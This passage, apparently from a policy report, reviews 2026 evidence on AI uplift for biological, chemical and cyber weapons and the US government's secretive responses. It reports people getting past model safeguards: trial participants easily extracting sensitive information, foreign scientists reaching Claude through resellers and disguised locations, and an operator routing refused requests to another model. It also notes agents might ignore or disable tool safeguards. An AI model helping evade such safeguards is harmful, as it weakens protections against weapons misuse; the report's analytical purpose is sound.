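| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | British testing of its biological safeguards; Action Plan six days after release; biodefence meeting the same month | Nothing known |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | No specific response known; CAISI agreement with Google DeepMind nine months later | Nothing known |
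| GPT-5, August 2025 | British testing of its biological safeguards | Nothing known |
| None (nuclear testing of Claude) | NNSA tests in a top secret environment; shared list of warning signs | NNSA's own material was already secret; Claude stayed on sale |

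## Uplift trials and system cards from late 2025 to mid-2026

When officials chose their mild responses in 2025, no company had shown that its model helped amateurs make a weapon. Researchers published better evidence in 2026, but it was mixed. In the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the whole task than novices without it. But AI helped people a great deal with problems they could solve on a computer. By June 2026, Anthropic thought its newest model could probably help expert teams develop new biological weapons.

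### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, recruited 153 people around Boston to find out whether AI helps beginners do real laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The organisers randomly assigned 77 to work with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to work with only the internet. The models had their safety filters switched off, and they included Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5, two of the models behind the 2025 designations.

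Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together these resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the middle three were the core of the test. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

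Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

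Other measures favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger (79.7% and 62.5%) and significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the last four tasks. In an analysis they added later, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, but a fivefold gain looks very unlikely.

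Hong and colleagues concluded that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work, though they probably helped a little. They warned against treating the result as a worst case, because newer biology systems make fewer errors and people are getting better at using AI. But the trial was easier than a real project because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so even the nine people who finished had not shown that they could do such a project on their own.

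### Forecasts and delays

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 40% with AI and 30% without it.

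Forecasters in the same survey also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an attack or a laboratory accident, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. For a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimated risk therefore roughly doubled when AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, a smaller increase than the phrase "serious uplift" might suggest. An official might still want to act on an extra 0.4 percentage points, given the size of the outbreak.

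One of the trial's senior authors discussed its limits in a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A government that waited for this kind of evidence would always get results about older models. The post proposed a new trial about every six months, with quicker tests in between, but acknowledged that this would only work for models whose developers can still tighten the safeguards after release, which rules out open-weight models.

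### Why AI helped more on a screen

A second trial, by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere, found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 novices who worked on biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They still got most answers wrong, with accuracy of more than 17%, compared with roughly 5% for the internet-only group. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI scored higher than experts without it, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models had their ordinary safeguards on, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from them.

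Both trials used models from the same period, so better AI can't explain why the gain was about fourfold on computer-based tasks but perhaps 1.4-fold in the laboratory. Part of the gap comes from scoring. Graders usually give a written plan credit for each good step, as they did in Anthropic's trial of Opus 4, but a laboratory participant who got the last step wrong failed the whole task. When Hong and colleagues counted partial progress, the AI group was ahead on almost every measure.

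Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, such as what healthy cells look like. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Novices also have trouble spotting bad advice. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and wrong materials. Participants with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Even in tasks done on a computer, novices can fail to get the full benefit of a model's ability. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them.

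This last problem could shrink even if the models don't improve. A trial's results depend on both what the model can do and how well people use it, and METR pointed out that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use it. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, for example. But participants who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells, so practice alone may not solve the problem.

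### People with training

Someone with training can catch more of a model's mistakes, so novice trials may miss the people AI helps most. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Trials with experts are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define. Most of the public evidence comes from small planning exercises in Anthropic's system cards.

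In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking ten chemists with doctorates to plan an attack with a new chemical agent. Seven had access to the model, and three had only the internet. The trial began to provide the chemical evidence that had been missing in 2025. Anthropic reported significant uplift, mostly at a moderate level. It said the plans were plausible on paper but relied on untested physics and faced production problems that the model couldn't solve. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the comparison group had only three people.

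In a biological exercise, each of five teams had a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but graders found critical gaps in every plan.

Anthropic's strongest sign of expert-level help came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

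This is impressive, but no team worked without the model, so the 72.5 days is an estimate and nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. There were also only six teams, and if specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The two rounds suggest that the model makes up for much of a generalist's missing knowledge, at least on paper.

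### Two thresholds in the 2026 system cards

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first, CB-1, is much like the 2025 threshold for help to people with basic training, but covers only known types of weapon. A model reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

On CB-1, little had changed since Opus 4. Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, and treated the model as if it had. The company said that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it may put less effort into determining whether a model has crossed it. That makes sense for a developer, but an official considering how to classify a model would want to know whether it has crossed the threshold.

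Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The model was too weak at generating new ideas and recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts, though Anthropic thought it might replace them in a few areas. It could probably speed up a well-resourced team working on a new biological weapon and materially improve its chances of success.

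Anthropic sold the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with extra filters that pass advanced biology questions to an older model. It planned to give vetted researchers fuller access. The company admitted that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered model, for instance by stealing the weights. It considered the overall risk of catastrophe from new weapons low, but higher than for any earlier model.

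Later system cards were less alarming. In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2. In September it decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 because the model showed poor judgment, produced few original ideas, and made mistakes that take considerable expertise to notice. Biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. No expert in Anthropic's tests had yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading expert. Anthropic still kept the extra biology filters.

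Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews system cards, quotes the model's card as reporting that no plan in a new research exercise scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes to its policy. For the 5.2 release, Anthropic kept the same division between a filtered model for everyone and an unfiltered one for approved organisations, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

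OpenAI and Google gave officials less reason to worry about a higher biological level. OpenAI's policy has a Critical level above High, the rating it gave ChatGPT agent in 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stayed below even the early-warning threshold for biology in November 2025. The companies had no common scale, so officials could not tell whether Anthropic's models were more dangerous or Anthropic was more cautious.

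### Agents that run biological tools

In all these tests, people still made most of the decisions. An agent, a model set up to plan and to operate other software, can make some of those decisions instead. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (31 July 2026) covers agents that run specialised biological tools, such as models trained on genetic data that predict the effect of a mutation or help design new sequences.

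These tools are normally hard to use because someone has to choose the right one, prepare the data, write code, interpret the output and feed it into the next tool. An agent could do much of this for someone who couldn't do it themselves. The brief cites a June 2026 RAND assessment in which agents could already choose and operate biological tools at a basic level. The Forum expected agents to manage longer projects with several tools "in the near future", possibly including automated laboratories that take orders remotely.

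The Forum distinguished two dangers. Agents could let more people use existing capabilities. They could also make more severe harm possible by helping skilled groups design something otherwise impractical. The first danger corresponds roughly to Anthropic's CB-1 and the second to CB-2.

Running a specialised tool differs from answering questions because a model that can't design a useful sequence itself may be able to run a tool that can. Testing the model and the tool separately could therefore miss the danger. In the laboratory trial, wrong DNA sequences were one of the things that held novices back, and a specialised tool might have corrected some of them.

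Agents are also harder to safeguard. A filter that checks one question and one answer may miss warning signs spread over many small actions, pieces of code and data requests. The Frontier Model Forum added that safeguards built into the tools are probably not enough, since an agent may ignore or disable them. It also said that agents might partly rebuild a restricted tool from published papers and open software. It recommended controls at several points, including screening DNA orders.

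The brief describes its findings as preliminary and does not measure how much an agent helps anyone. If its concerns are right, classifying a frontier model would cover the model but not the biological tools used with it, many of which are already public.

### The public evidence in July 2026

The evidence available at the end of July 2026 did not establish that AI lets amateurs make biological weapons. The best laboratory evidence suggested that the models of 2025 were not the frighteningly good guides imagined in *AI 2027*. But that evidence was a year old, and the trial was too small to rule out a doubling. This uncertainty would have made it hard to classify a finding of novice uplift under Executive Order 13526.

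The case based on experts was stronger. Anthropic, a leading developer, had stated against its commercial interest that its model could probably help a skilled team build a new kind of biological weapon. That judgment relied on exercises with only a few dozen participants, and the company had designed and interpreted most of the exercises itself. Still, the finding would have justified funding a larger expert trial and asking Anthropic for the details it had not published.

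The June system card also linked the theft of weights by a rival state to the spread of biological weapons, two risks that most forecasters had treated separately. Anthropic now described a biological capability that would be useful to a state, in a model that a determined state might well be able to steal. This is a better reason to guard the weights than to withhold the test results, which Anthropic had already published in summary.

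Officials also had CAISI's unpublished results, which may have given them reasons to be more or less worried than the public evidence suggests.

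## Secret benchmarks and an export order: the response to cyber findings in 2026

In 2026 the US government made part of its work on frontier models secret because of findings about hacking, not biological or chemical weapons. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, and withheld it from the public. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could match it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), and the White House was considering an executive order.

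Officials later classified a test for such models and the threshold for considering a model dangerous. They also forced two Anthropic models off the market for 18 days, persuaded OpenAI to limit a release, and wrote review rules that they refused to publish. They are not known to have classified any model's weights or any company's own test results.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Most of its tasks concern computer security in general. Section 2 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian government systems, and to help places such as rural hospitals and community banks get better defensive tools. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate finding software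 flaws and distributing fixes. Section 4 makes hacking with AI a priority for federal prosecutors.

Section 3(a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", and for a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own model's results.

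The government didn't need new powers to keep the tests and the threshold secret, because it developed both itself. Companies can still publish their own results.

Clause (b) asks officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could use it to find out whether a model still in development is covered, and then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. The developer could also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early and use it to protect critical infrastructure. In the order, the 30 days run up to the release to these partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. If the partners then have the model to themselves for a few weeks, the public waits longer than 30 days.

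Under clause (c), section 3 does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This is weaker than a ban on licensing because it only limits what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

The 2026 order does not mention biology or chemistry, although President Biden's 2023 order covered both. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be covered only if it was also good at hacking. This may not exclude many of the strongest general-purpose models, since they tend to be good at both. But a biological finding can't start the process by itself, and a specialised biological tool would probably never qualify.

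The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for members of Congress, identified other gaps: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The briefing also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Classifying biological findings would create the same problem, because officials would first have to gather the most dangerous ones in one place.

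### The June export order

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a named export. The letter covered Claude Mythos 5 and its newly released public version, Claude Fable 5.

The order's legal basis was the Export Administration Regulations, which rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They allow the department to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule, and can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The regulations apply regardless of who owns the technology, so the department avoided the main legal obstacle to classifying a private company's model.

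The stated reason was national security, and published accounts connect it to hacking. The trade outlet PYMNTS attributed the controls to "potential security concerns", and the Congressional Research Service described the suspended model as one "showing advanced cyber capabilities". Mythos 5 was also the model that Anthropic thought could probably help expert teams develop new biological weapons. There is no public evidence that biology played a part, although the dates alone could make the letter look like the response to a biological finding that forecasters had expected.

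The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, including Americans, probably because an online service usually doesn't know its customers' citizenship.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported on 24 June that the NSA, which is responsible for the new cyber threshold, had also lost some of its access to Mythos 5, one of the strongest cyber models. The export letter may not be the whole explanation, because the Pentagon was in a separate dispute with Anthropic at the time and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

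Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. The next day Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, reported that both models would return to their users.

The letter restricted access but, as far as is known, made nothing secret. The weights stayed with Anthropic, which had already published its system card, including the biology findings. Classification could instead have hidden the weights and test results while customers continued to use the model.

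### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, but instead gave it to a small group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch, and was starting with a limited preview at their request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as possible.

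Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, said the government had vetted them, and PYMNTS said the administration had approved them. OpenAI also said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, the administration cleared the model for a broad launch. No known legal order had required OpenAI to wait, so it could presumably have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products because of an export letter.

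Nobody outside the negotiations could tell what requirements GPT-5.6 had to meet to be cleared. *License to model* (2026), a July briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, noted that the government had not yet published the procedures, standards or definitions for its voluntary framework. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals an opaque, "almost vibes-based system" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS. He thought the government had overreacted to predictable problems because it had dismissed the risks earlier and hired too few experts.

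Like the restriction on Anthropic, this one limited access to the model, but it was milder because some customers could use the model throughout. OpenAI's weights and test results did not become any more secret.

### A framework that is unclassified but unpublished

The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said it was complete but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark, and officials treat the threshold as classified too. The framework is unclassified, but the official said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also would not disclose when companies would start using the framework.

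An official who leaked the classified threshold could lose a security clearance and perhaps face prosecution, while someone who described the framework would at most break a promise of confidentiality. Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from several people who described it anonymously to reporters. Outsiders cannot check the document, so some details may be wrong.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. On 4 August officials took a larger group of companies through the final version. The group included Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), and Nvidia staff took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, and Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting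 guidelines* (2026) reported that the companies were therefore relying largely on memory. It also reported that the final version had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model caused before its release.

Companies without an invitation knew even less. Smaller AI labs objected, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics feared the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. Allied governments didn't know whether they could count as trusted partners.

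Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the most detailed account. According to its sources, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. This definition seems broader than the order's, which depends on cyber capabilities alone. It could include a model that is dangerous mainly for its biological capabilities, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials would use it that way.

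During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. It is unclear whether the limits apply to the company's employees, the government's or both. These measures resemble the isolated networks and restricted circles in the forecasts of secret AI, but they would be temporary and the company would have agreed to them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. If companies do so, the high-security period would come at the end of development, after months in which a spy could have stolen an earlier version.

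Open-weight models are exempt. The framework reportedly states explicitly that nothing in it restricts an open model after release. The exemption covers the models that are hardest to control, including the leading Chinese ones. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials at the August meeting said they were considering whether to include open-weight models. They are not known to have included them since.

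The White House has also resisted requests to publish the framework. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for its release in a letter (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In October two Democratic senators wrote to ask how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. No later publication is known.

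Even the list of participants is private. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The administration was more open about a separate agreement, the White House Accord, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

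### The cryptography findings of December

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves kept a dangerous result secret, in consultation with the government. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

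The companies had reported the findings to the government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms, and the exact dates of discovery. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also added safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

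This is much more secrecy than any company had applied to a biological finding. Anthropic had published many of its test scores for Opus 4 and Mythos 5, but in the cryptography case the public learned little beyond the existence of a problem and what to do about it. The government is not known to have classified the companies' findings, and the companies said they had chosen the restrictions themselves. The NSA may well have classified any analysis it did.

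The arrangement resembles the NSA's earlier voluntary review of encryption papers, and is probably easier to run because it involves two companies instead of a whole academic field. But the joint statement acknowledged that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

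Complete secrecy would have defeated the purpose, because thousands of organisations have to replace the vulnerable cryptography and will not hurry unless told to. On 2 December the NSA called for a faster switch, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in another statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. The companies and the administration coordinated their statements on 5 December partly to calm people.

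Officials who learned of a serious biological finding might face a similar choice. They could keep the method secret, but DNA suppliers and health agencies would need enough detail to prepare, and a vague warning could cause alarm without helping them much.

### The dispute over de facto licensing

The table sets out what became secret or restricted in each episode.

| Episode | Weights | Access | Thresholds | Results |
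|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | High-security storage during the government's review, reportedly | Government may get covered models up to 30 days before trusted partners | Classified | Government's benchmark results presumably classified; companies' own results unaffected |
| Export letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Stayed with Anthropic; not classified | Closed to the public for 18 days | None published | No new secrecy known |
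| GPT-5.6 | Stayed with OpenAI; not classified | Selected partners only for 12 days | None published | No new secrecy known |
| Cryptography findings | Companies tightened security around their strongest models | Models were already unreleased | None involved | Companies withheld methods, affected algorithms and dates |

The government intervened most in commercial models in June, when it restricted who could use them but not information about them. Critics therefore mostly accused it of licensing AI, and fewer discussed classification.

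The Center for American Progress makes the fullest version of this argument. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together did, because the government now sets the standards for powerful models, decides who gets them early and approves their release. It says the June export letter starkly contradicts the order's clause against licensing. It also fears that secret rules could let an administration play favourites, by giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or by delaying a company it disliked while a competitor went ahead.

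The contradiction is legally doubtful, since clause (c) limits only section 3 and the department used a separate power. "Licensing" seems a fair description of what happened in June, because two companies had finished products that they wanted to sell to the public, and each waited until officials agreed. Whether the term still applied by the autumn is less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models, so any approval process did not block those releases, but outsiders can't tell whether officials asked for changes or delays.

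The critics disagree about the remedy. RANE warned that limiting releases and exports could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. The Center for American Progress worried more about unchecked presidential power, though it accepted that the action against Anthropic's models might have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

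Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight to a civilian agency. She told Nolan that it should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The choice of agency matters for secrecy because the NSA routinely handles classified work, while the Commerce Department's CAISI was set up to lead unclassified tests.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a smaller change. Officials could keep the tests classified but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or general capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. Biden's 2023 order had such a public threshold. Computing power is a poor predictor of how well a model can hack, and a public screen would flag some harmless models. But a developer could check whether a planned model met the threshold before training began.

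## The government response to biological findings in 2026

In 2026, officials responded much less forcefully to biological findings than to cyber findings. They issued a classified benchmark and an export order in response to the cyber findings, but met the biological ones with staff work, company briefings, research money and a voluntary accord. No public account of these measures includes a proposal to classify a model, its weights or a company's test results. That did not change in September, when Anthropic reported that scientists with links to foreign states had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons.

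### The White House returns to biosecurity

By August 2026 the administration was rebuilding some of the biosecurity staff it had cut in 2025. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that officials increasingly feared AI could make deadly pathogens easier to create. The first visible step was probably a response to Ebola rather than AI. The Jerusalem Post, citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that the White House reopened its pandemic preparedness office that spring, after an outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

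In early August, Politico reported that the White House was starting an initiative on biological risk, involving its cybersecurity office and a senior official from the health department. The cybersecurity office was a slightly odd choice for a biological problem, but it probably knew the AI companies better than the remaining biosecurity staff did, because the National Cyber Director already helped decide which AI models count as covered frontier models. At the Pentagon, a former health official who had led the rapid development of a COVID-19 vaccine was looking for ways to use AI against pandemics and to deter biological warfare.

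The US Army was planning for the possibility that prevention fails. Its September strategy aims to have soldiers ready to fight and win "in a bio-contested environment" by 2035 (Tucker, 2026, *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it*).

The Washington Post, citing a person familiar with the meetings, reported that OpenAI held several briefings on biological risks for the White House and half a dozen agencies. Nobody has published what the company told officials. The officials could have classified their own analysis of the briefings, but not OpenAI's findings.

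Outside government, RAND published a report in August with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes them as ranging from limiting access to dangerous information and materials to detecting misuse early. The proposal closest to secrecy is tiered access to biological data. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, wants large public projects to produce data for curing diseases, with only legitimate scientists able to use the data sets most open to misuse. Guerra worried more about open tools and data from universities than about drug companies, which already keep much of their data to themselves.

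Unlike classification, tiered access could still admit a foreign scientist with no security clearance. The American advisory board wanted a similar arrangement for the bird flu papers in 2011, and someone would again have to decide who counts as legitimate. Restricting data that scientists now share freely could also slow research.

### Restricted models for biodefence

The companies were already using tiers of access. OpenAI has worked with the administration to provide Rosalind, a version of GPT designed for biodefence. Anthropic announced in August that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. However, it kept this kind of research ability out of the general version of its most capable model.

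Britain made access to such models part of its official response. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published on 24 October, announced an independent non-profit laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has committed another £100 million in computing power and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models through the Rosalind programme. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Two thirds of the announced "up to £300 million" therefore consists of the companies' own products and services.

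The laboratory will work with Britain's health, animal health and defence science agencies, and with universities and companies in Britain and abroad. If the United States classified the models, most people at these organisations would need special arrangements to use them. The British plan assumes that a model can be dangerous enough to need vetted users and still be useful to many of them.

### Five cases of misuse

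Most evidence about biological uplift had come from tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, added evidence from customers' use of its models. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

The people involved were working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. They reached Claude by disguising their location or buying access through resellers. Several had state funding or worked on projects for state institutions.

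Three of the cases involved viruses:

- A group wanted help with a grant application for research that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests.
- A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters on newer models confined this work to Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company estimated that they gave mostly clerical help.
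- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters did not stop it.

The other two involved toxins and venoms. Both researchers described largely medical aims, such as new painkillers, and both worked on state-supported programmes. One told Claude to describe some of the substances vaguely in official progress reports. Anthropic's filters let most of this work through by design, because the company had built them to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential. Anthropic concluded that filters could not reliably detect a trained scientist's intent, and that it could safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only by vetting users.

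Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the chikungunya case, it also worked with partners to take down the resale network and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. The operator had also arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude refused. Strict controls on one company's model may therefore achieve little if a comparable model has looser controls.

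### What the cases did not establish

Anthropic did not accuse the scientists of intending harm. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said it did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. The same work could help develop vaccines. Anthropic also wrote that the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats that Claude had made worse. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

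The company withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, partly because exposure could harm people who had done nothing wrong. Outsiders therefore cannot check its account. The cases also do not measure uplift, because there is no comparison group of similar scientists working without Claude.

ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that older models such as Claude Opus 4 were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research. This is consistent with the 2025 designation of Opus 4, which was about people with basic training. Anthropic could have been unsure about novices in 2025 while being confident about experts. By 2026 it could no longer give the same assurance about experts using its newer models.

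The cases involve both foreign states and biological weapons, which most earlier forecasters had treated as separate fears. Classifying the weights would not have prevented any of these cases, because the scientists used the model as customers do, and a company can sell access to a model whose weights are secret. Requiring an export licence for access would fit the problem better, but Anthropic already barred users in these countries and struggled to tell who its users were. A legal ban would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

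### Reactions in Washington

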